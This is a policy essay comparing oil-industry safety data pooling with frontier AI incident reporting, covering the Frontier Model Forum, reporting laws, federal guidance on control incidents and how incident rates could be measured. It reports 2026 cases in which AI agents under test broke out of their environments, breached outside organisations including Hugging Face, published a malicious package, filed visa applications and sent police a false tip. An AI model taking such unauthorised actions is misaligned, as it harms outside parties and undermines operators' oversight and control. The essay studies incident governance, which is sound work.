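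The same objection applies to claims about single companies. OE Digital says the Life-Saving Rules "have been proven to save lives", and cites a 75% fall in deaths at Shell after it introduced its rules in 2009. That figure compares deaths before and after the rules, without a similar company for comparison. The rules were also Shell's own, so even if they had caused the fall, it would be weak evidence about the effect of pooled data.

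The companies in the database have changed as well. Reported hours rose by 61%, from 2,579 million for 2022 to 4,159 million for 2024. The industry can hardly have grown that fast, so most of the increase must be due to changes in which companies reported and how much of their work they included.

| Region | Hours in 2022 (millions) | Hours in 2024 (millions) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle East | 507 | 1,171 | +664 |
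| North America | 331 | 756 | +425 |
| Asia and Australasia | 486 | 877 | +391 |
| All other regions | 1,254 | 1,355 | +100 |

Most of the Middle East's increase came in the 2023 data, when seven more companies reported. North America's came a year later, when its hours nearly doubled even though two fewer companies reported worldwide.

The records of minor injuries may help explain what happened in North America. For 2023, all the hours worked in the database came with data on medical treatment cases. For 2024, 364 million hours came without it, and for 2025 the hours without it were almost all in North America. Most likely, at least one large company there that doesn't report those cases began sending data in 2024. IOGP's secretariat could easily confirm this.

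These changes have a large effect on the TRIR. Companies in the Middle East record very few injuries per hour, and the region's share of the hours grew from 20% in 2022 to 32% in 2025. To remove that effect, one can take each region's TRIR for 2025 and weight it by the region's hours in 2022:

adjusted TRIR = sum of (regional TRIR in 2025 × regional hours in 2022) ÷ total hours in 2022 = 0.87

The published TRIR fell 17% over those three years, from 0.90 to 0.75, but nearly all of that improvement disappears when the regional mix is held constant. The same adjustment raises the 2025 FAR from 1.35 to 1.57, though this figure is much less reliable because regional death rates are based on so few deaths.

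Holding regions constant doesn't account for changes within a region. In the Middle East, reported hours doubled in 2023 while deaths fell from 11 to four. The existing contributors may have had a much better year, or new contributors may have added many hours and very few deaths. IOGP could distinguish between these explanations by publishing separate rates for companies that reported every year, without naming them.

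### What the injury rate misses

Many companies judge their safety by the total recordable incident rate (TRIR), because they have too few deaths to compare from one year to the next. In *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (2021), Matthew Hallowell and colleagues tested whether the rate is a reliable measure, using 17 years of data on more than three trillion hours of work. They found that 96% to 98% of the variation in the rate was random, and that recordable injuries had no discernible link to deaths.

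A company's TRIR can vary widely from year to year by chance. Suppose a company works 50 million hours a year and its true TRIR is 0.8. It should expect 40 recordable injuries, but the actual number would fall between 28 and 53 in 19 years out of 20. Its published rate could be 0.56 one year and 1.06 the next with no change in safety. At the same true rate, a company with 5 million hours should expect four injuries but could easily have one or eight, so a bonus for a manager there who lowers TRIR would mostly reward luck.

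This criticism doesn't apply to IOGP's overall rate, which is based on about 2,700 injuries a year. Chance would normally change a count that large by no more than about 4%. The overall rate has a different weakness, which is that most of the injuries have little to do with what kills people. In 2025, slips and trips caused 195 of the 916 lost work day cases but no deaths. Land transport accounted for only 22 of the cases but ten deaths.

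The number of recordable injuries per death has therefore varied widely. It was 60 in 2016, 122 in 2020 and 53 in 2025. IOGP concedes in its draft that this "challenges the traditional notion" that lesser injuries warn of deaths. It also sees little if any correlation between a region's injury rates and its death rate.

The TRIR has some value, though. It moved in the same direction as the FAR in seven of the nine years after 2016. The exceptions were 2018, when the TRIR rose by 3% and the FAR fell by 8%, and 2025, when a warning was most needed but the global TRIR didn't rise. Injury rates did rise that year in four of the seven regions, including Asia and Australasia, where deaths went from three to 18. But the rate there rose only from 0.53 to 0.59, and few safety managers would have read that as a sign of 15 more deaths.

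### Lessons that companies already had

Most deaths come from familiar dangers, which is the opposite of what we would expect if sharing prevented accidents by telling companies about dangers they didn't know. "The risks are not new", Frost wrote. He reports that each year since IOGP published its nine Life-Saving Rules in 2018, between 75% and 93% of fatal incidents have involved a breach of at least one rule. The figure for 2025 was 85%.

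IOGP's leaders have made this point for years. Gordon Ballard, then its executive director, told OE Digital in 2017 that the data showed "only failures to learn" or to apply what companies had learned. He said low oil prices were no excuse. In 2012, the six most common causes of fatal and high potential events in IOGP's data included poor hazard identification, supervision, training, judgement and work procedures. All five were still among the ten causes companies cited most often for fatal incidents in 2025.

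"Breach" is a stronger word than the evidence behind these percentages supports. IOGP's draft describes the same kind of figure as the share of incidents that the rules cover and might have prevented. The rules cover an incident in which someone stands under a load because nobody has marked out the lifting area, but that person may not have knowingly broken a rule. Companies cited an intentional departure from procedures in only one of the 40 fatal incidents in 2025, but cited inadequate hazard identification or risk assessment 25 times.

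Fatal incidents that no rule covers can serve as a rough comparison group. If companies had steadily adopted the rules and the rules had worked, the share of fatal incidents covered by a rule should have fallen. The rules covered 14 of 15 fatal incidents in 2021, 25 of 29 in 2022, 13 of 17 in 2023, 18 of 21 in 2024 and 34 of 40 in 2025, which shows no clear decline after 2022. There were too few uncovered incidents to rule out a modest benefit, but a large one should have been visible.

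Companies' accounts of their own learning differ from IOGP's. They cited the standard cause code "Failure to report/learn from events" nine times for the about 242 fatal incidents of the past ten years, and not at all in 2024 or 2025. Either most of them believe they had learned the lesson and someone failed to follow it, or they would rather not choose that code.

Better sharing of ordinary safety lessons could also hardly have prevented some deaths. Assaults and other violent acts killed 23 of the 164 workers who died between 2021 and 2025. Most of the others died in familiar ways, and they probably lacked supervision, equipment and time rather than information. Frost himself sees "inconsistent application and effectiveness of proven controls", and one of IOGP's current aims is to get its guidance to more front-line workers.

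### Evidence from the chemical industry

The best studies of voluntary safety schemes are of Responsible Care, which the US chemical industry's trade association set up in 1989 after accidents such as the one at Bhopal. Every member had to adopt six codes covering more than 100 management practices, in areas such as pollution prevention and process safety. The association also ran workshops where companies exchanged methods. Members assessed their own progress each year, and the association had expelled nobody for falling short.

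Unlike IOGP's scheme, Responsible Care had a natural comparison group, because many American chemical companies never joined the association. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) compared members with non-members using the toxic emissions that US law requires plants to report. The data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the companies were in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

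A pound of one chemical can be far more harmful than a pound of another, so King and Lenox gave more weight to chemicals for which a smaller spill triggers an emergency report. A pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit and measured how far each plant was above or below that level.

Members were dirtier than similar companies to begin with. They improved no faster after joining, and in the simpler statistical models they improved more slowly. That difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, so they were cautious about claiming that the programme did harm but more confident that it had not helped its members.

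The study also found that toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period. The improvement sped up after Responsible Care began, but mainly among non-members, so looking only at the industry's total could have misled people into crediting the programme. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned public attention towards companies outside it.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, reached a much more favourable result for accidents. They built a database of 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 companies between 1988 and 2001, and estimated that taking part reduced accidents by about three a year for every 100 plants, or roughly 70%. The accidents were serious ones, with at least one death or three people in hospital, according to Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides, *Does industry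 self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran tried to account for the fact that companies choose whether to join. If companies with dangerous plants are more likely to join, a simple comparison will make the programme look worse than it is. They therefore used pressure from regulators over pollution as what economists call an instrument, something that pushes companies to join but does not otherwise affect accidents. Companies under more pressure were more likely to join, and the researchers attributed to the programme only the differences in accidents that went with that pressure.

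The result depends on the debatable assumption that pollution regulators affect accidents only through Responsible Care. A company under pressure over its emissions might replace old valves and pipes with new ones that are less likely to leak or burst. The estimate would then attribute to Responsible Care some of the safety improvement that regulators caused.

The two studies probably disagree mainly because one measured accidents and the other measured emissions, not because their methods differed. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, who also wrote the accident study, used instruments again, this time to study emissions from 3,278 plants over the same years. They found that members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to comparable plants, which is closer to King and Lenox's result than to their own on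 accidents. An explosion can destroy a company's own plant and kill its own workers, and Finger and Gamper-Rabindran put the industry's losses from accidents at $3 billion to $5 billion a year, whereas emissions mostly harm people living nearby. A company therefore has its own reasons to use advice on preventing explosions, even if nobody checks, but it gains much less from advice on cutting emissions.

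On that reading, outside checks might add little to accident prevention, and some evidence supports this. From 2005, Responsible Care required members to have an outside auditor certify them. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic compared the change in accidents at members' plants with the change at other plants, using data on 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010. They found no statistically significant effect from certification. However, serious accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit.

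The accident study is the best evidence that a trade association can make dangerous work safer without legal authority. It is only indirect evidence for IOGP, because Responsible Care required its members to adopt safety practices, whereas IOGP's members can submit data and read the report without changing anything. Nobody has separated the effect of Responsible Care's codes from the effect of companies learning from each other.

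### How long a proper test would take

IOGP could set up a comparison of its own, because companies adopt its guidance at different times. But deaths are now so rare that a fair test would be slow. Suppose that half the hours in the database came from companies using some new measure and half from companies that were not, and that the measure prevented a fifth of fatal incidents. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% threshold, the number of fatal incidents needed in the group without the measure is:

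(1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 + 0.8) ÷ (1 − 0.8)² ≈ 353

The whole database has averaged about 24 fatal incidents a year, or 12 in each half, so the test would take about 29 years. Detecting the effect of a measure that halved fatal incidents would take about four years.

A test that also counted near misses could be much quicker. IOGP is asking members in 2026 for data on incidents that could have killed or permanently impaired someone in slightly different circumstances, and there should be many more of these than deaths. They would be useful for such a test only if companies reported all of them, not just a selection as they do with high potential events.

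## What frontier AI developers share about incidents now

AI companies publish no equivalent of IOGP's annual report. They exchange some information privately through an industry body, announce some incidents themselves, and have to report a few to governments.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The organization most like IOGP is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. It had the same six members in May 2026, according to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). They include most of the largest American developers, but not xAI or any Chinese company such as DeepSeek.

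Like IOGP, the Frontier Model Forum presents its members' views to governments. Its *Publications* page lists testimony to a congressional subcommittee in June 2026 and several responses to US government consultations.

On 28 March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share safety information. It had spent about a year working out the scope and legal protections with the companies' experts and lawyers, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Sharing is voluntary, and what a member shares has to fall into one of three categories:

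- weaknesses in a model, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards)
- threats, meaning attempts to break into or manipulate a model, and information about who is behind them
- dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously

The agreement also limits recipients to nine uses of the information, all related to safety or security, such as improving safeguards, designing tests and preparing for incidents. A company that tells its rivals about a flaw therefore has some assurance that they won't use the details to build a better product. The Forum also designed the system to comply with antitrust law, since regulators can treat exchanges between competitors as collusion.

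The agreement doesn't create a register of incidents. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes information sharing, which is continuous and mostly forward-looking, from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies a government after a specific event. The Forum "is not involved in mandatory incident reporting," according to its slides for a May 2026 workshop.

If a model under test attacked another company, its developer could presumably share that as a weakness or as an example of autonomy, but the agreement's published terms don't require it to. The arrangement is closer to IOGP's old safety alerts than to its annual data, because companies share individual items when they choose to and nobody counts them.

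### What the Forum publishes

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported that its members had successfully shared information under the agreement, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. Its *Progress Update* doesn't give the number of items or name the companies that sent them. In a brief in May, the Forum credited the sharing with "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but gave no example that an outsider could check. Readers can't tell whether all six companies share every week or one supplies nearly everything. IOGP's readers can at least see which companies contributed and how many hours of work their data cover.

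The most specific outside account of sharing through the Forum is a news report by Ghaffary and Eastland (2026), which reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using it to exchange information about Chinese competitors that extract results from American models to improve their own. The companies have an obvious interest in sharing this information because each loses money when someone copies its model, and warning the others reveals no failure of its own. It is much more embarrassing for a company to share an incident in which its own model attacked an outsider.

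By 10 September 2026 the Forum had listed 18 issue briefs and five technical reports. Judging from the titles, I found none that contained incident statistics or alerts about single incidents. In the eight weeks after the attack on Hugging Face became public, the Forum listed only one new publication, a brief on AI agents and biological tools. Its members may have discussed the attack in private.

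No one publishes pooled incident statistics from frontier AI developers' own records. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor collect cases, but mostly from news reports. They are useful for finding examples, but they can't include incidents that a company has kept to itself.

The Forum plans to try out sharing with frontier developers that are not members, and to explore sharing with governments. Three of its members, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, were also planning a separate safety standards body without government oversight, to start in late 2026 or early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026).

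### The incidents of 2026

Four of the Forum's six members disclosed in 2026 that their models had reached outside organisations during testing.

| Developer | Outside party | When it happened | When it became public | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three organisations | From April | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Google | An outside organisation | May | September | Google confirmed it |
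| OpenAI | Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and software | 11–13 July | 16 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Meta | An outside organisation | Before August | 5 August | Meta |
| Anthropic | US State Department | May and August | October | Anthropic |
| Anthropic | Philadelphia police | 18 July | October | Anthropic |

The dates for Anthropic's first disclosure come from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), and the dates for Hugging Face come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

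The last two rows differ from the others because the models submitted things to public bodies. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes both. In one, a model that was supposed to fill in a practice form filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the State Department, which processed none of them. In the other, a model sent the police a false tip.

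The table is far from complete. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that the four companies disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions between July and October, and that about half of these reached an outsider. The article, by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, puts the real number at more than 80. Mitiga may benefit from a high count, but without a shared definition of an incident, two careful people could easily reach very different totals.

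Meta and Google both named the same outside tester, Irregular. A misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had also left Anthropic's test machines set up wrongly, according to TechRadar. Like oil companies that share contractors, AI companies that hire the same testers could benefit if the first to notice a problem warned the others.

### How long disclosure took

The public first heard about the attack from its victim, Hugging Face, which announced it three days after it ended. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI and two outside groups, METR and Redwood, published investigations in late August.

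Developers took much longer to disclose other incidents. Google confirmed its May breach after about four months, and OpenAI notified Australia of another breach after 84 days, according to TechRadar. Companies disclosed some cases only after independent researchers found them, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

A company can be slow to disclose an incident because it was slow to discover it, not because it was hiding something. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false tip to the Philadelphia police, until around 28 September, and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay, but nearly all of it came before Anthropic knew about the tip. Better monitoring would have shortened the delay, while a legal deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would have made almost no difference.

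Even the slowest of these disclosures was quicker than IOGP's annual report. Unlike IOGP's data, they named the company reporting the incident, but they often withheld the victim's name. Anthropic's October report left out the names of the systems its models had reached, and a State Department official supplied the details of the visa applications, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*.

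The disclosures seem to have helped other companies find incidents of their own. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after the attack on Hugging Face, developers quickly identified similar cases that nobody had discovered or disclosed. Anthropic's first announcement came two weeks after Hugging Face's. Some companies might have been checking already, but the timing suggests that one public account led others to look through their own records. The oil industry's figures could not demonstrate this benefit of sharing.

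### Duties under state and European law

As of mid-September 2026, the US had no general federal law requiring developers to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models, according to *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026). California, New York and the European Union have each passed laws that require reporting.

| Law | What the company reports | Deadline | Recipient | What becomes public |
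|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in a 24-hour case, an authority such as the police | An anonymised summary each year from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents | 72 hours after the company determines that one has occurred | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | An annual report from that office |
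| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Serious incidents | Without undue delay; the code sets 2 to 15 days for a first report | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No routine publication |

California's law, which took effect in January 2026, is the closest of the three to IOGP's scheme. Companies' individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must combine them into a yearly public summary that omits names and anything that would reveal trade secrets or endanger security. Members of the public can also report incidents to the office.

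The first summary could be nearly empty, however, because the law sets a high threshold. It counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, causes actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
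- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, cites California officials as saying that the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the state's reporting threshold. The state's summary therefore does not have to include what was probably the best-known AI incident of the year. IOGP would have a similar problem if it counted only explosions that killed people.

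New York's duty starts on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). It gives companies much less time than California does. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law, so the act's threshold will probably be high too.

The EU defines a serious incident more broadly. Besides death and serious harm to health, the definition covers serious harm to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of laws that protect fundamental rights. The duty applies to developers of general-purpose models that the EU considers capable of causing large-scale harm.

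The code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the act, sets the reporting deadlines. A company must first report disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten and other serious harm within 15. It must then update the report at least every four weeks and send a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, but the act's reporting duty applies whether or not a company signs.

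OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the Hugging Face attack, according to GovAI, though the attack led to no report under California's law. EU officials have to protect confidential information and trade secrets in what companies send them. The EU also doesn't require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share lessons with each other. A rival could therefore learn less from OpenAI's notice than from the investigations OpenAI published voluntarily.

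General business laws cover a few more cases. US securities rules require companies with publicly traded shares to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. These rules apply to Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, and may soon apply to Anthropic, which filed for a stock market listing in October. But an incident that damages someone else's systems may not matter to the developer's own investors.

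A pending federal rule would require most larger companies in 16 critical sectors, including information technology, to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours, probably from early 2027 (the National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026)). The duty falls on the company that experiences the incident, so the victim would probably have to report a breach like the one at Hugging Face.

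### Whether the law should cover near misses

GovAI wants lawmakers to make companies report near misses, along with incidents during training, testing or internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of serious cases, and a trial of legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.

The Forum would leave most near misses to voluntary sharing. It warns that very broad reporting duties could overwhelm regulators with minor reports, and that companies will share less with each other if sharing means they must also report to a government. Its members would have to do the reporting, so they have an interest in narrow rules. The warning about volume is reasonable, but the mandatory US scheme for blowout preventer failures has handled thousands of reports, most of them minor.

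All these laws also focus on the largest developers. Matias and Zhang argue that incident reporting has to reach beyond them. They cite researchers at the University of Toronto, who showed in June 2026 that models anyone can download could power a self-spreading computer worm. The developer of such a model may never hear about an incident on a stranger's private computer, so developers' reports can't be the only source of information.

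### Federal plans since October

President Trump created a task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October 2026 and gave it 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to make recommendations. "Super intelligence" is his administration's term for AI. Within days, the task force told developers that they had to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. It described this as a national security duty, not a voluntary step, but specified no penalty and no way to check compliance, according to UA.News.

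On 16 October the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary federal guidance for companies that train or test advanced AI agents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) gives developers a common definition of an incident, which they had lacked. Under this definition, a control incident occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set on the task or the controls that ensure human oversight, even if nobody outside the company is affected.

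A control near miss is an event in which the operator kept control but there was a foreseeable or imminent risk of losing it. IOGP's high potential events are similar, but IOGP judges them by how badly someone could have been hurt, while the agencies judge near misses by how close the operator came to losing control. The agencies exclude actions that an attacker tricked the agent into taking. This keeps the category clear, but TechRadar objects that it leaves out cases where a hijacked agent harms an organisation.

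Voluntary guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA asks companies to share control incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA and, where appropriate, to give the public details as early as feasible (The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*). NIST also plans to set up a group for companies and others to exchange lessons from incidents (MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*). If companies take part, NIST could eventually hold the first pooled set of AI incident reports based on a single definition.

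The voluntary approach may not last. On 17 October Jay Clayton, who heads the task force, cited the visa applications as an example of why the task force was considering mandatory reporting (MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026)). Emil Michael, its vice-chair, is designing the reporting process and described progress on national standards for it at a meeting on 12 November.

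Participants at the same meeting discussed protecting companies from legal consequences if they come forward, but news reports differ on which companies. Shorouk News, an Egyptian newspaper relaying a Bloomberg report, described a proposal to limit liability for 12 months so that AI companies would report serious incidents. Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, described relief for companies that suffer attacks. CNA's account also concerns potential victims, specifically operators of critical infrastructure, so a proposal to protect victims is more likely. It would encourage victims such as Hugging Face to come forward but do little for a developer worried about being sued.

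A 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats may also lapse. It was due to expire in December 2026.

On 28 October Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, also proposed a small international pilot for sharing AI incident reports, starting with agreed incident categories and a list of what to share (The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*). He wants the pilot to include serious failures and near misses that businesses and governments encounter when they use the models, because most safety information now comes from the developers.

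## Whether an industry association could do this for frontier AI

The Frontier Model Forum already has members, lawyers and a signed agreement to share safety information, so it could probably start collecting incident reports sooner than anyone else. Some people would give that job to an independent organisation or a government instead.

### The case for the industry body

The Frontier Model Forum argues that companies should share near misses voluntarily because sharing depends on trust, and companies stop sharing if a report might lead to a fine, a lawsuit or an advantage for a rival. It limited its own sharing agreement to a few kinds of risk so that the information would reach the technical teams working on them. It also warns that short legal deadlines can force a company to explain an incident before it has investigated.

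The Forum accepts formal reports to governments for serious incidents, if the law defines those incidents precisely, and doesn't claim that voluntary sharing is enough for everything. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, comes closer to that claim. He argued in September that developers already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). He was talking about the speed of development, but the same reasoning would apply to reporting.

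The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found that the details of how members implement and use the agreement were unclear. A yearly count of shared items and a list of the companies that sent them would address that criticism.

### The case for a neutral custodian

A company might tell a neutral body things it would not tell a group of its rivals. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes such a body, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of technology companies, published the draft on 4 August. SAFE would take confidential reports of incidents and near misses, notify the organisations affected and look for safeguards that keep failing. No single company or part of the industry would control its findings. It could publish tests and detection rules that other companies can run, which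 are more useful to an engineer than an account of another company's incident.

According to Cybersecurity Dive, the draft would also give members four business days to report an incident to the exchange and 30 days to publish a preliminary report, though legal and security limits could extend the 30-day deadline.

SAFE is modeled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator of American aviation. Pilots report to NASA, which cannot punish them. The FAA can, but it generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also cites the aviation system as an example of confidentiality encouraging reporting.

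SAFE would copy the confidentiality but not the waiver. It offers no formal legal protection to companies that disclose damaging details, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share. But Nvidia helped draft the proposal, along with Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat. None of the five belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, whose members have the most to disclose.

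A custodian could also take reports from companies that use AI models but don't develop them. By early 2026, hundreds of thousands of agent tools were in circulation, and half of the downloaded agents could work in unconstrained environments, according to Matias and Zhang. An association of six developers will not hear about most of what those agents do.

### The case for a legal duty

California and the EU already had reporting laws in the summer of 2026, yet the public learned about that summer's incidents from researchers, victims, government testers and the companies' own announcements. GovAI takes this as evidence that the laws have gaps. Its brief, by Zaheed Kara, recommends a duty to report near misses, rules on what data developers must preserve, more reliable ways of tracing an agent to its developer, and someone to check that a company has fixed what failed. An industry association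 can ask its members for all of this, but the most it can do to a member that refuses is expel it.

GovAI's proposal would be new in most places. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found no instrument with a binding duty to report near misses. The EU's code of practice defines near misses but lets developers decide which are important enough to pass on. The same survey points to some financial rules that make firms group their incidents to look for a common cause. Such a duty would have fit the case of four AI developers whose models broke out of the same tester's environment.

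Reporting can be compulsory without exposing companies to punishment. India's AI guidelines propose a national incident database where reports carry no threat of a penalty. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests giving companies that disclose near misses legal protection or credit with the regulator.

A developer could use all three channels, reporting break-ins to a government, near misses to a custodian and jailbreaks to the Forum. The main disagreement is over near misses, which the Forum wants developers to report at their discretion and GovAI wants them to be required to report. Offshore companies in the United States failed to report more than a third of safety valve failures even though the law required them to. This suggests that GovAI is right to want a requirement, but that a requirement would also need inspectors.

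### What to divide incidents by

Whoever holds the reports will need a measure of exposure, and hours worked has no obvious equivalent for software. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) uses self-driving cars to show why exposure matters. A crash count is of little use for judging risk without the distance driven, and serious crashes are so rare that it takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving to show a difference in safety.

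Existing collections of AI incidents cannot be used to calculate an incident rate. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) catalogues publicly disclosed failures of AI agents, and warns that its counts mostly reflect who publishes incidents. One independent research site supplied the largest block of its records. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) compared an index of incidents with an index of usage and found usage rising substantially faster than incidents. But its incident index mixes actual harm with lawsuits and with misuse that companies blocked, and its usage index mostly covers consumers.

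Anthropic has published something closer to a real rate. After the attack on Hugging Face, it searched 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In six of them, Claude had broken into real organisations' systems:

6 ÷ 141,006 × 100,000 = 4.3 runs per 100,000

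A developer could choose between at least three exposure measures.

| Exposure measure | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Test runs | Developers already log them | One run may take ten steps and another several hundred, so adding short runs lowers the rate |
| Agent hours | Closest to hours worked, and allows for long runs | Faster chips fit more actions into an hour |
| Deployments | Shows how many settings a model works in | One deployment may serve ten people or ten million |

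Agent hours look like the best of these, although they add up quickly. About 1,200 agents took part in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. If all of them had run throughout the three days of the attack, they would have run for a total of 86,400 hours, about as many as 43 full-time employees work in a year. IOGP accepts a similar compromise when it divides leaks by hours worked.

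Detection is a bigger difficulty. A death on a rig is hard to overlook, whereas Anthropic's earliest incidents went unnoticed in its logs from April until July. The two victims it had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything either. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A developer that searches more of its logs will find more incidents and so look more dangerous than one that searches less. The fairest denominator for incident rates is therefore the hours of agent activity that a person or monitoring system has reviewed.

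### Counting one fault or many

Companies would also have to agree on what counts as one incident. Irregular is the security company whose test environments were involved in the breaches at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes the later disclosures as the same underlying issue that one customer had first reported. Anthropic counted three incidents of its own, each in a different test scenario, across six runs. In one of them, Claude published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems then ran. Depending on what is counted, the total could reasonably be one, three, six or more, and Irregular has an obvious interest in the lowest number.

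Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem, but IOGP partly addresses it by counting fatal incidents and deaths separately. AI developers could likewise count incidents separately from affected runs. A shared tester could also report a fault once on behalf of all its clients, much as one partner reports for a jointly owned oil field.

The table below shows what an annual summary might look like. **All its figures are invented.** It counts control incidents as the federal agencies' October guidance defines them.

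| Setting (invented data) | Developers reporting | Agent hours (millions) | Hours reviewed (millions) | Control incidents | Runs involved | Incidents per million hours reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 6 | 40 | 10 | 12 | 340 | 1.2 |
| Developers' own tests | 6 | 5 | 4 | 10 | 31 | 2.5 |
| Tests by outside firms | 5 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 14 | 8.0 |
| Internal use | 6 | 60 | 6 | 15 | 22 | 2.5 |
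| Total | 6 | 107 | 21 | 45 | 407 | 2.1 |

In this example, internal use and developers' own tests have the same incident rate per hour reviewed. If the table had divided incidents by all agent hours, internal use would have looked eight times as safe as the tests, only because developers reviewed a tenth of it. The rate per hour reviewed would still be too high if companies reviewed their most suspicious runs first, so some of the review should be a random sample. Work by customers' agents would need a separate table, because the developer often can't see what happened.

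The number of incidents depends heavily on how "incident" is defined. OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents in September, according to an Axios report that Fladgate summarises. A table that used such a broad definition would mostly measure how hard each company had looked for incidents.

### Anonymity among six companies

IOGP's contributors can hide among 56 companies. Suppose that each detail in an incident report rules out half of the companies that remain. After *k* details, the number left is:

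companies left = companies at the start ÷ 2^k

Six details are enough to identify one company among 56. Three are enough to identify one of the Forum's six members, and each member can also rule itself out before it starts reading.

Irregular's own account shows how easily an unnamed company can be identified. Irregular named no clients in it but wrote that "one of our customers" first disclosed the issue on July 30. Anthropic's public post about Irregular has the same date, so anyone who searches for it can identify the customer.

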